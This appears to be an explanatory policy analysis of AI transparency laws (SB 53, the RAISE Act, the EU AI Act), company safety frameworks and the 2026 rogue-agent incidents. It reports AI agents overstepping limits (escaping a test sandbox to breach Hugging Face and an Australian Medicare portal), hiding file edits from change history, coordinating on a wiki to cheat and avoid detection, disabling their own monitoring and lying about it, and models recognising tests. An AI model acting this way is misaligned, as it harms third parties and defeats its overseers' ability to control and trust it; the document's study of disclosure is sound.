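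A company could reply that Article 2(6) exempts anything developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo answers that using AI to build commercial models is product-oriented research, which the act treats separately. He compares this to EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product or scale up its production. The comparison is reasonable, but chemicals law sets a limit of one tonne a year, and AI research has no comparable measure. The European Commission could also define scientific research more broadly than he does.

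A more difficult objection is that, under Recital 97 itself, the duties for models don't apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. A model that summarizes staff meetings would probably meet both conditions, but one that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot, or helps to train its successor, is arguably essential to the product. Pistillo also notes that the Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. The act probably covers the internal models that cause most concern, though a company could make a respectable case that it doesn't.

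How much the AI Office learns depends on whether building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market. Kwon and Casper accept the argument from Recital 97 that it does. Yet they also write that regulators will mainly see general frameworks for internal models, because the Code of Practice requires a detailed model report only when a provider places a model on the market. These positions conflict because, under the Recital 97 argument, the detailed report should also be due when a provider builds a model into an internal system.

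### Proposals for what companies should report

Since SB 53 leaves the content of the confidential summaries largely to companies, Delaney and colleagues propose a template, which would also satisfy the New York and EU rules. A company would argue that its internal use is acceptably safe against two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses or steals one. For each threat, the report would cover three factors:

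- means, or whether the model or person has the ability to do serious harm without detection;
- motive, or whether they are inclined to, judged for models by tests that offer an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved;
- opportunity, or whether access limits and monitoring would stop them.

A new report would be due every three months, or within 14 days if a more capable model or a serious incident undermined the previous argument. Details about insider threats would go to regulators in a separate confidential annex, since a malicious employee could exploit them.

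Companies following the template would also explain any recommended evidence they leave out. Delaney and colleagues argue that without an explanation, a reader can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. This rule would help Cal OES more than most of the template's other rules, because without it, a summary that is missing an assessment looks complete.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers disclosure to the public as well as to regulators. It includes models that the company also sells, if it uses them for sensitive work such as training or testing other models. Its proposals fall into four categories, each with its own risks.

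| Category | Example of a disclosure | Risk of disclosing it | Way to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, for instance in hacking | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own work | Publish after a delay, or in general terms |
| Usage | Which tasks models do, and how long they work without human direction | Competitors learn about workflows, and the company may attract criticism | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
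| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors its models and tests that monitoring | Attackers or a misaligned model learn how to evade it | Share sensitive details through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits, and who has access | Weak practices become public, so the company may avoid examining them | Agree to keep outside reviews confidential |

Charnock and colleagues would prioritize four questions that should take companies little effort to answer: which worrying behaviors the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

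Confidentiality deals well with the risks from competitors and attackers, but less well with the risk in the last row, since a company may still prefer not to discover something it would have to report to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders will struggle to verify the reports. They still think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record would count against them if the truth came out, but that deterrent depends on someone being able to reveal the truth.

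### Mythos Preview: a timeline

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that an early version had been available for internal use since February 24. That was 42 days before the announcement, which explains the "at least six weeks" that Delaney and colleagues report.

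Before February 24, Anthropic restricted the model to a small group for 24 hours while staff checked whether it might damage the company's own systems, the first time it had held such a review. The model passed, but wider use then led to a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits wouldn't appear in the change history. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation and it shut down similar evaluations that other staff were running. Anthropic acknowledges that it wasn't aware of this level of risk when it first deployed the early versions internally.

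The table sets out what each law required during these six weeks, assuming that the model met the computing thresholds.

| Law | Owed to the public | Owed to officials |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Transparency report by April 7 | Summary of any assessment of internal risk, normally every three months; report of any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovery |
| RAISE Act | Nothing, as the law was not yet in force | Nothing |
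| AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Notice that the model was in development; a model report, due at the start of internal use or only at release, depending on how one reads the act |

California's public report was due when the partners received the model. Anthropic never put the model on general sale, but the partners' access counted as deployment because the definition requires only that a third party receive the model. Anthropic published the system card on the day of the announcement, but it had already shared early versions with some external pilot users. The report was due earlier if those users received the model mainly for their own work, because the statute exempts access only when its "primary" purpose is evaluation. Anthropic lists feedback from pilot use among the evidence for its safety assessment, which supports the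 exception, but a pilot often serves both purposes, so which one was primary is open to argument.

Cal OES may have learned of the model slightly before the public was due to. If the first three-month period began when SB 53 took effect in January, a summary was due to Cal OES around April 1, five weeks after internal use began. The 24-hour review was arguably the kind of assessment a summary must cover. But Anthropic could have chosen another reasonable schedule, and the filings are confidential.

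It is harder to decide whether Anthropic had to report any of the incidents to Cal OES. Hiding edits from the change history looks like deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. SB 53 counts such deception as a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Anthropic concluded that the risk from misaligned behavior was very low, though higher than for its earlier models. A company that reaches this conclusion in good faith can reasonably decide that it has nothing to report, and no official is likely to review that decision.

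New York's law would have added little even if it had been in force, since its duties closely match California's. Under Pistillo's reading of the EU rules, the model report would have been due on February 24 if staff in the EU could use the model from that day. The AI Office couldn't have enforced that deadline at the time, because it gained its enforcement powers only in August.

Under the proposal by Delaney and colleagues, a regulator would have received a full report by March 10, four weeks before the announcement. But a report written on the first day would have been misleadingly reassuring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* stresses that the most concerning behavior emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use. An early notice therefore needs a follow-up once staff have used the model for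 some weeks.

### What companies volunteer

Companies also voluntarily publish information about internal use. Charnock and colleagues give several examples. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its autonomous programming agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. It has also described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average.

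Such statements give outsiders some idea of how far AI is speeding up a company's research. They also weaken the objection that any disclosure about usage would reveal too much. Charnock and colleagues argue that general public summaries would only slightly extend what companies already declare. But an average productivity figure needs context, because it doesn't show how the company worded its survey questions or who answered them. Delaney and colleagues recommend surveying staff about such gains with attention to both.

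Companies also choose what to disclose voluntarily and when, and they can stop at any time. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, so it would probably not cover an inflated productivity figure. A productivity figure also doesn't show how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews, which bears more directly on safety.

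### Does a release deadline produce rushed reports?

The transparency report is due at or before release, so a commercial decision about when to launch sets its deadline. A company that hurries to launch ahead of a rival also has to hurry its report, and may drop tests that take too long. The time available may be getting shorter. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, while METR had three weeks to test GPT-5. OpenAI's own testing of GPT-5 may have lasted longer. The system card for Mythos Preview also shows slight signs of haste. A day after publishing it, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings, both minor errors in a document of more than 240 pages.

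Charnock and colleagues warn that companies might rush or misreport if they had to file a report after every significant change, but they still favor such reports, with no more than 90 days between them. Delaney and colleagues would reduce the work by letting companies reuse recent evaluations and submit brief reports when little has changed.

A release deadline is also easier to check than a quarterly one, because anyone can see whether a company has launched a model without a report, whereas only Cal OES can see that a confidential summary is late. A report at release can draw on weeks of internal use, which is how the incidents with Mythos Preview got into its system card.

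Haste is therefore a good reason to add regular reports, but not to abolish the report at release. A more serious problem with tying reports to release is that some models may never be released. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because doing so would also help competitors. Charnock and colleagues add that reports tied to a product can omit internal work unrelated to it.

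### Who outside could know that a model exists?

People outside the company often know about an unreleased model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups for testing, including government organizations, and shared early versions with pilot users. Cal OES may learn of a model from a summary, and the AI Office from a notification. But the company selects the testers and can require them to keep what they learn secret, and officials must protect the information they receive, so the public is unlikely to hear about the model from any of them.

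People with no connection to the company may learn that a model exists only when it affects them, as when models under test breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Otherwise, they usually have to wait for the company to disclose it. The February 24 date is public because Anthropic included it in the system card. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself, SB 53 would not have required it to publish a transparency report. Anthropic also publishes risk reports voluntarily, but the most recent one before the announcement discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's predecessor.

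Kwon and Casper argue that "internal observers may be the only reliable source of information about violations". This claim is narrower and more convincing than the claim that only employees can reveal a model's existence. An outside tester can confirm that a model exists and measure what it can do, but is much less likely to know whether the company skipped an assessment it had promised in its framework, or gave the model access to systems that the company's rules put off limits. Staff who work with the model every day are the most likely to notice such violations.

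## Audits of published safety documents and the evaluation results they leave out

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can compare the transparency report with the company's framework and look for anything the company promised but didn't deliver. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, has found several apparent gaps this way, at companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI. But this comparison reveals a missing result only if readers had some reason to expect it.

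### What counts as a summary?

SB 53 requires large developers to provide "summaries" of their risk assessments and the results. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, does not define the word. A developer need not name its tests, give scores, explain its methods or identify the model version it tested. It can put the summaries in a system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model. The legislature encouraged but did not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

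Suppose a report says only this about biological weapons: "We assessed the model's ability to help with them and found the risk acceptable." The company could argue that the sentence summarizes both the assessment and its result. The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 lists the two separately, so a bare conclusion is not enough. The Attorney General's reading is better, but a company could probably satisfy it by adding a single score.

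The duty also covers only assessments that a developer carries out under its framework. If a research team runs an experiment out of curiosity and gets an alarming result, the company can leave it out by arguing that the experiment wasn't part of a framework assessment. Since the developer writes the framework, it largely decides which tests the duty covers.

In the act's findings, legislators wrote that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and they called for standardized reporting. But the sections that create duties don't set a standard format. Two companies can therefore test for the same danger in different ways, report numbers that can't be compared, and both comply.

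### How results go missing

A reader who looks for a result and can't find it may be facing any of four situations:

1. The company never ran the test.
2. The company ran the test but did not report the result.
3. The company reported the result without the method, or without the threshold that would show whether the number is worrying.
4. The company ran the test on a different version of the model.

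Whether a safeguard applies can depend on a capability that the developer has no robust way to measure. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its hacking ability "High" under its Preparedness Framework. Gallagher says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article, that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure such autonomy.

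According to Fortune (2026), The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked this ability, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. Even if OpenAI's interpretation was sincere, a company shouldn't assume that a model lacks an ability the company can't measure.

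When Google updated Gemini 3 "Deep Think" the same month, it may have both relied on tests of the wrong version and left other test results unreported. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further safety tests, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch, but Google did not point to any published results from them.

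A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model already. The timing makes this plausible, but Deep Think's higher score doesn't prove it, because a reasoning mode can also score higher by using more computation on each question. Google could resolve this by naming the model it tested, but SB 53 does not clearly require it to do so.

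OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how omitting details of test methods can make results harder to interpret. Six days after publishing the card on September 3, OpenAI revised its section on alignment, meaning how far the model acts as its developer intends. The revision clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training the model, and how a "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to that training. If a model has practiced on situations like those in the test, a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Readers of the first version had less information to judge whether this was a problem. OpenAI also added that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

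### The Midas Project's case against OpenAI

The Midas Project's most detailed allegation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company released in May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI lists four categories of risk in it:

- cyber offense;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
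- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections;
- loss of control, when people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

For most of these, OpenAI defines three tiers of increasing capability. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks, though not as well as an expert, and deceives people only when heavily prompted in narrow scenarios. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people or software monitoring its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. Readers who saw a published rating of Tier 2 or 3 would therefore know that OpenAI doubted it could catch the model misbehaving.

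The Midas Project examined three releases that followed: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned any of them a tier in any category. The system cards also had no sections for the four categories. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini calls the lack of a loss-of-control assessment striking because recent incidents with rogue AI agents have drawn attention to that risk.

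OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had rated the models under that older framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and finds that none reaches "High" in AI self-improvement. Forlini reports that OpenAI rated Astra "critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level.

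These ratings fill some of the gaps, as the table shows.

| Category in the May framework | Tiers defined | Nearest rating that OpenAI published | Could a reader infer the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | "High" for GPT-5.6, "critical" for Astra | Probably |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | "High" for GPT-5.6 in biological and chemical risk | Probably, for those two risks |
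| Harmful manipulation | None | None | There is no tier to infer |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | Below "High" for GPT-5.6 in AI self-improvement | No, because self-improvement is only part of the category |

The complaint is weakest on manipulation. OpenAI says in the framework that it is still developing a way to assess this risk and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. SB 53 also doesn't list manipulation as a catastrophic risk. Forlini's article describes OpenAI as promising a tier in every category, which somewhat overstates the framework's commitment. OpenAI commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and never explicitly promises to publish them.

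The Midas Project has a much better argument on loss of control. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and publishes details of its assessments at launch. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for these models, SB 53 required it to summarize the assessment and the result. If it made no such assessment, it probably failed to follow its own framework, which would also violate SB 53.

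OpenAI's best answer is that it reported the assessment under other headings. Astra's system card covers alignment and ways a model might game human oversight, and the framework treats misalignment and deception as sources of loss of control. SB 53 doesn't prescribe headings, so a court might accept this answer for the assessment. It would be harder to accept for the result, because a reader still can't tell whether OpenAI thought Astra could reliably evade its monitoring.

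The penalty would be small in any case. If a court counted one violation for each release, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

### Why a vague framework is safer

OpenAI is in this position because its legally binding framework included tiers that its system cards then didn't use. If the framework had described OpenAI's approach only in general terms, the Midas Project would have had little to compare the system cards against. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to leave detailed promises out of the binding framework and make them only in a voluntary one, if at all.

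Gallagher argues that Anthropic has separated its legal obligations from its voluntary commitments. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for legal compliance instead of using its more detailed, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the binding framework defines risk tiers but does not commit the company to any particular safeguard when a model reaches one. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher writes for an advocacy group and judges the company harshly, but the separation is easy to verify and has clear legal advantages for Anthropic.

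A company can also limit a specific promise by interpreting it narrowly. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could object because both the threshold and the score were public. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, just within the limit. That may be a coincidence, but readers cannot tell from the score alone how many times xAI ran the test or which settings it used.

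Independent audits like those Illinois will require would only partly solve this problem. An auditor who checks a company against its framework has no grounds to object if the company skipped a test it never promised there. For this reason, Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework.

A state could let companies choose their tests and still require them to report, for every category in their frameworks, which tests they ran, on which model version, with what result and against what threshold. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

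### What transparency scores measure

Some audits compare companies by scoring what they disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants AI transparency standards written into law, published one, *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, before SB 53 existed. It scored seven leading models from 2024 out of 100 points, using 21 metrics. Meta's Llama 3.2, whose weights anyone can download, scored 88.9. The six closed models ranged from 62.5 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 19.4 for xAI's Grok-2, with OpenAI's o1-preview at 44.7.

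The comparison also found that only Meta described its tests in enough detail for outsiders to verify the results. The others routinely left out how they had formatted the questions or which settings they had used. Each company chose its own set of benchmarks, often dropping one once its models had mastered it. ARI also describes "documentation drift", in which a company keeps updating a model until the published documents no longer describe the version people use. Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with so little explanation that developers began calling the new version Claude 3.6.

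These scores cover only seven models, all of them now old, so they are little help in judging which company is most open today. Because the index awards points for what a company discloses, as any similar index would, a company that ran ten tests and reported only the nine favorable ones could get the same score as one that reported all ten. Metrics such as openness about a model's architecture also have little to do with catastrophic risk, so a company can raise its total without revealing anything about its models' dangers.

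Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That is few enough for a small nonprofit to compare each company's new system cards with its framework.

### What no reader can catch

The Midas Project built its cases from material the companies had made public. It compared a company's framework, which showed what to expect, with a system card, test score or reply to a question that seemed not to match it. If a company leaves out an unfavorable result that nobody expected, there is no such mismatch to find.

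A hypothetical developer tests whether its model helps untrained volunteers plan dangerous laboratory work. It uses a version without the usual refusals to see what the model can do. In a one-day trial, volunteers with the model complete 5 percent more steps correctly than volunteers without it. In a two-week trial, they complete 40 percent more. The developer reports only the one-day trial. Its framework promised a study with volunteers and the system card contains one, so an audit would find nothing missing. Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment, because the public version refuses the questions.

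Some people besides employees would know about the second trial. The volunteers would know that it took place, though probably not the overall result, and outside evaluators might have helped under a confidentiality agreement. An employee is still the most likely person to reveal an omission like this.

Outsiders sometimes know what to ask and still get no answer. After OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether those models met its "critical" threshold for hacking, but the company did not respond. The founder of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of OpenAI's policy suggested the models had met it. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report, which might have answered the question, because the models were in use only inside the company.

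Readers who see only a model's rating also can't check the judgment that turned test results into that rating. OpenAI writes that its tests measure only proxies for dangerous abilities, and that deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It says it has erred on the side of caution, treating some models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. But companies also have reasons to err in the other direction. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting to them could have forced a costly slowdown. He does not believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

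Employees also lack some of the missing information. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model performs worse because it recognizes a test, the company's own staff may believe the reassuring result. A whistleblower could reveal colleagues' doubts about the test, but not the model's actual capabilities.

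### What the ban on misleading statements adds

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to the required documents and can also cover blog posts, interviews and replies to journalists if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework.

OpenAI has said it is confident in its compliance. If a court found that the company had not followed its framework, the Attorney General could argue that this statement was also misleading. OpenAI would rely on the good-faith exception, but the exception also requires the statement to have been reasonable, so sincere belief in an unreasonable reading of the framework would not protect the company. OpenAI would have a fair chance of showing that its reading was reasonable, because wording such as "where appropriate and practicable" is so flexible.

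The ban is less effective against omissions. In the imagined case of the two trials, the developer would probably break the law by writing "our trials found little benefit to untrained users", because that sentence describes all its trials and one contradicts it. The statement "A one-day trial found a benefit of 5 percent" would be true but would leave out the other trial. The Attorney General could still call it a misleading half-truth, since readers would take it as the developer's best evidence, but the case would be harder to win. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to publish narrow statements and avoid general reassurances.

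Either case would require proof that the second trial existed. The ban doesn't help anyone discover a missing result, but it means that an employee who reports one may be giving the Attorney General evidence of a violation.

### The first lawsuit

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes the case as concerning deceptive safety claims.

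Two allegations in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* closely resemble violations of SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company failed to comply with its own internal policies. However, the title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

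The older laws have advantages for a prosecutor. The unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices in general, so Bonta does not have to show that a statement concerned catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The older law also has no good-faith exception like SB 53's. Because it lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws, SB 53 could still play a part in the case. The allegations remain unproven, but if the first major case over an AI company's safety claims can succeed without SB 53, the new ban may matter less than its supporters hoped.

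The complaint also shows what an official can learn without an employee's tip. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. But the office says that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

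## How the rogue agent incidents of 2026 became known

An AI agent is a model that takes actions by itself to complete a task, such as running programs or using websites. In 2026 the public learned of several cases in which agents entered other organizations' systems or got around their developers' controls. No frontier AI law is known to have forced any of these disclosures. They came from a victim, outside researchers, a government and the developers. Where the dates are known, the news took between five days and more than three months to become public.

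| Incident | Who first noticed | Who first told the public | Time from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI admitted its part on July 21 | 5 days, and 10 until OpenAI's part came out |
| German developers' wiki | The site's moderator, by June | Outside researchers, September 4 | More than three months |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI, by August 12 | Australian government, September 24 | About 14 weeks |
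| US government websites | OpenAI and the research lab Transluce | Both, September 25 | Unknown |
| Three companies' systems | Unknown | Anthropic, soon after OpenAI's July disclosure | Unknown |
| Agents weakening OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI | OpenAI, October 20 | Unknown, though the cases were recent |

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way to get online and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and first made it public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not yet know which model the agents ran on, according to eSecurity Planet's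 *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, while acknowledging that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 contains a less flattering sequence of events:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
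- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test who were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed the software store, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They took it offline, and testing resumed on July 7.
- On July 17, a day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
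- On July 19 another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it connected its agents to the breach.

OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Some of their colleagues had known for weeks. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

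OpenAI's role might well have become known without its cooperation. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared notes on July 20, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, which would probably have led an investigator to OpenAI eventually. But nothing on Hugging Face's servers could have shown that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May.

Hugging Face, the victim, also published details sooner than OpenAI. On July 24, with executives across the industry demanding more information, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune. Fortune reported on July 29 that Hugging Face had published a 23-page account within days, with OpenAI's help, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its own blog post. OpenAI's full report followed about four weeks later.

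### The German wiki

DseWiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May, OpenAI's agents started using it to exchange messages, including some about how to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. The site's moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents made backups. The episode stayed out of the news until September 4, when a group of researchers published their findings and Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

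The researchers had found the site in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agent activity. They suspected OpenAI partly because about half the users had given themselves names that suggested a link with the company, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft servers of a kind that OpenAI sometimes uses. Public server logs also showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. The names and traffic are weak evidence by themselves, since an agent can call itself anything and many companies rent Microsoft's servers. The employees' visits are stronger evidence, and also suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew about the site before the researchers published.

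The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, which removed most of the remaining doubt. According to Gizmodo, it wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. A spokesperson had told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that breach. That is a fair reason for the August report to omit it, but OpenAI could have published a separate report.

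### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 19 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the breach, although the agent had left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found it later, in a review of billions of past agent runs. The company told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

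The Australian government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident in November, after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what. They make it possible to divide up the 97 days between the breach and the first public news:

| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach, or did so at some point before August 12 |
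| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI had a record of the breach but had not told Services Australia |
| September 10 to September 24 | 14 | The agency had OpenAI's email but the public did not know |

The email went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Nine days passed before it reached the prime minister's office. Meanwhile, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

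The Australian government spoke publicly about the breach before OpenAI did, Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late notice, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. The government caused part of the delay after September 10, but OpenAI could have shortened the 29 days before that date, because a company that finds its agent has broken into a foreign government's server doesn't need that long to find a better contact than a public inbox.

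### US government websites and three companies

The day after the Australian news, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. They had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to nonpublic information and no changes to SEC systems, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

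On the same day, Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, reported a more serious incident in which agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a Department of Education website and failed. Transluce had found data about the agents on the open web and told OpenAI about it. It had also found activity aimed at other federal and state sites, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. The Department of Education said its reviews showed no impact on its website or databases, so it apparently had no reason to raise an alarm.

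Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed such incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement led them to search their own records, or made it easier to publish what they had already found. It is less clear whether the three hacked companies had noticed the intrusions themselves.

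### Two cases that stayed inside OpenAI

On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior could be a "benign" form of excessive persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' October report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

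No outside organization was breached in these incidents, so there was no victim to notice them and no public website for researchers to search. The public knows about them because OpenAI decided to publish them. In September, under heavy pressure after the wiki episode, OpenAI had introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such behavior, and it can change that framework at any time.

### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

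The critical safety incidents that developers must report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovery are of four kinds:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

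In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied this definition to the Hugging Face breach. They ruled out the first three kinds of incident because each requires actual harm of a sort that did not occur. Most people would call what happened in July a loss of control, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt.

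That leaves deception, which has three elements. A report is due only if the incident meets all of them.

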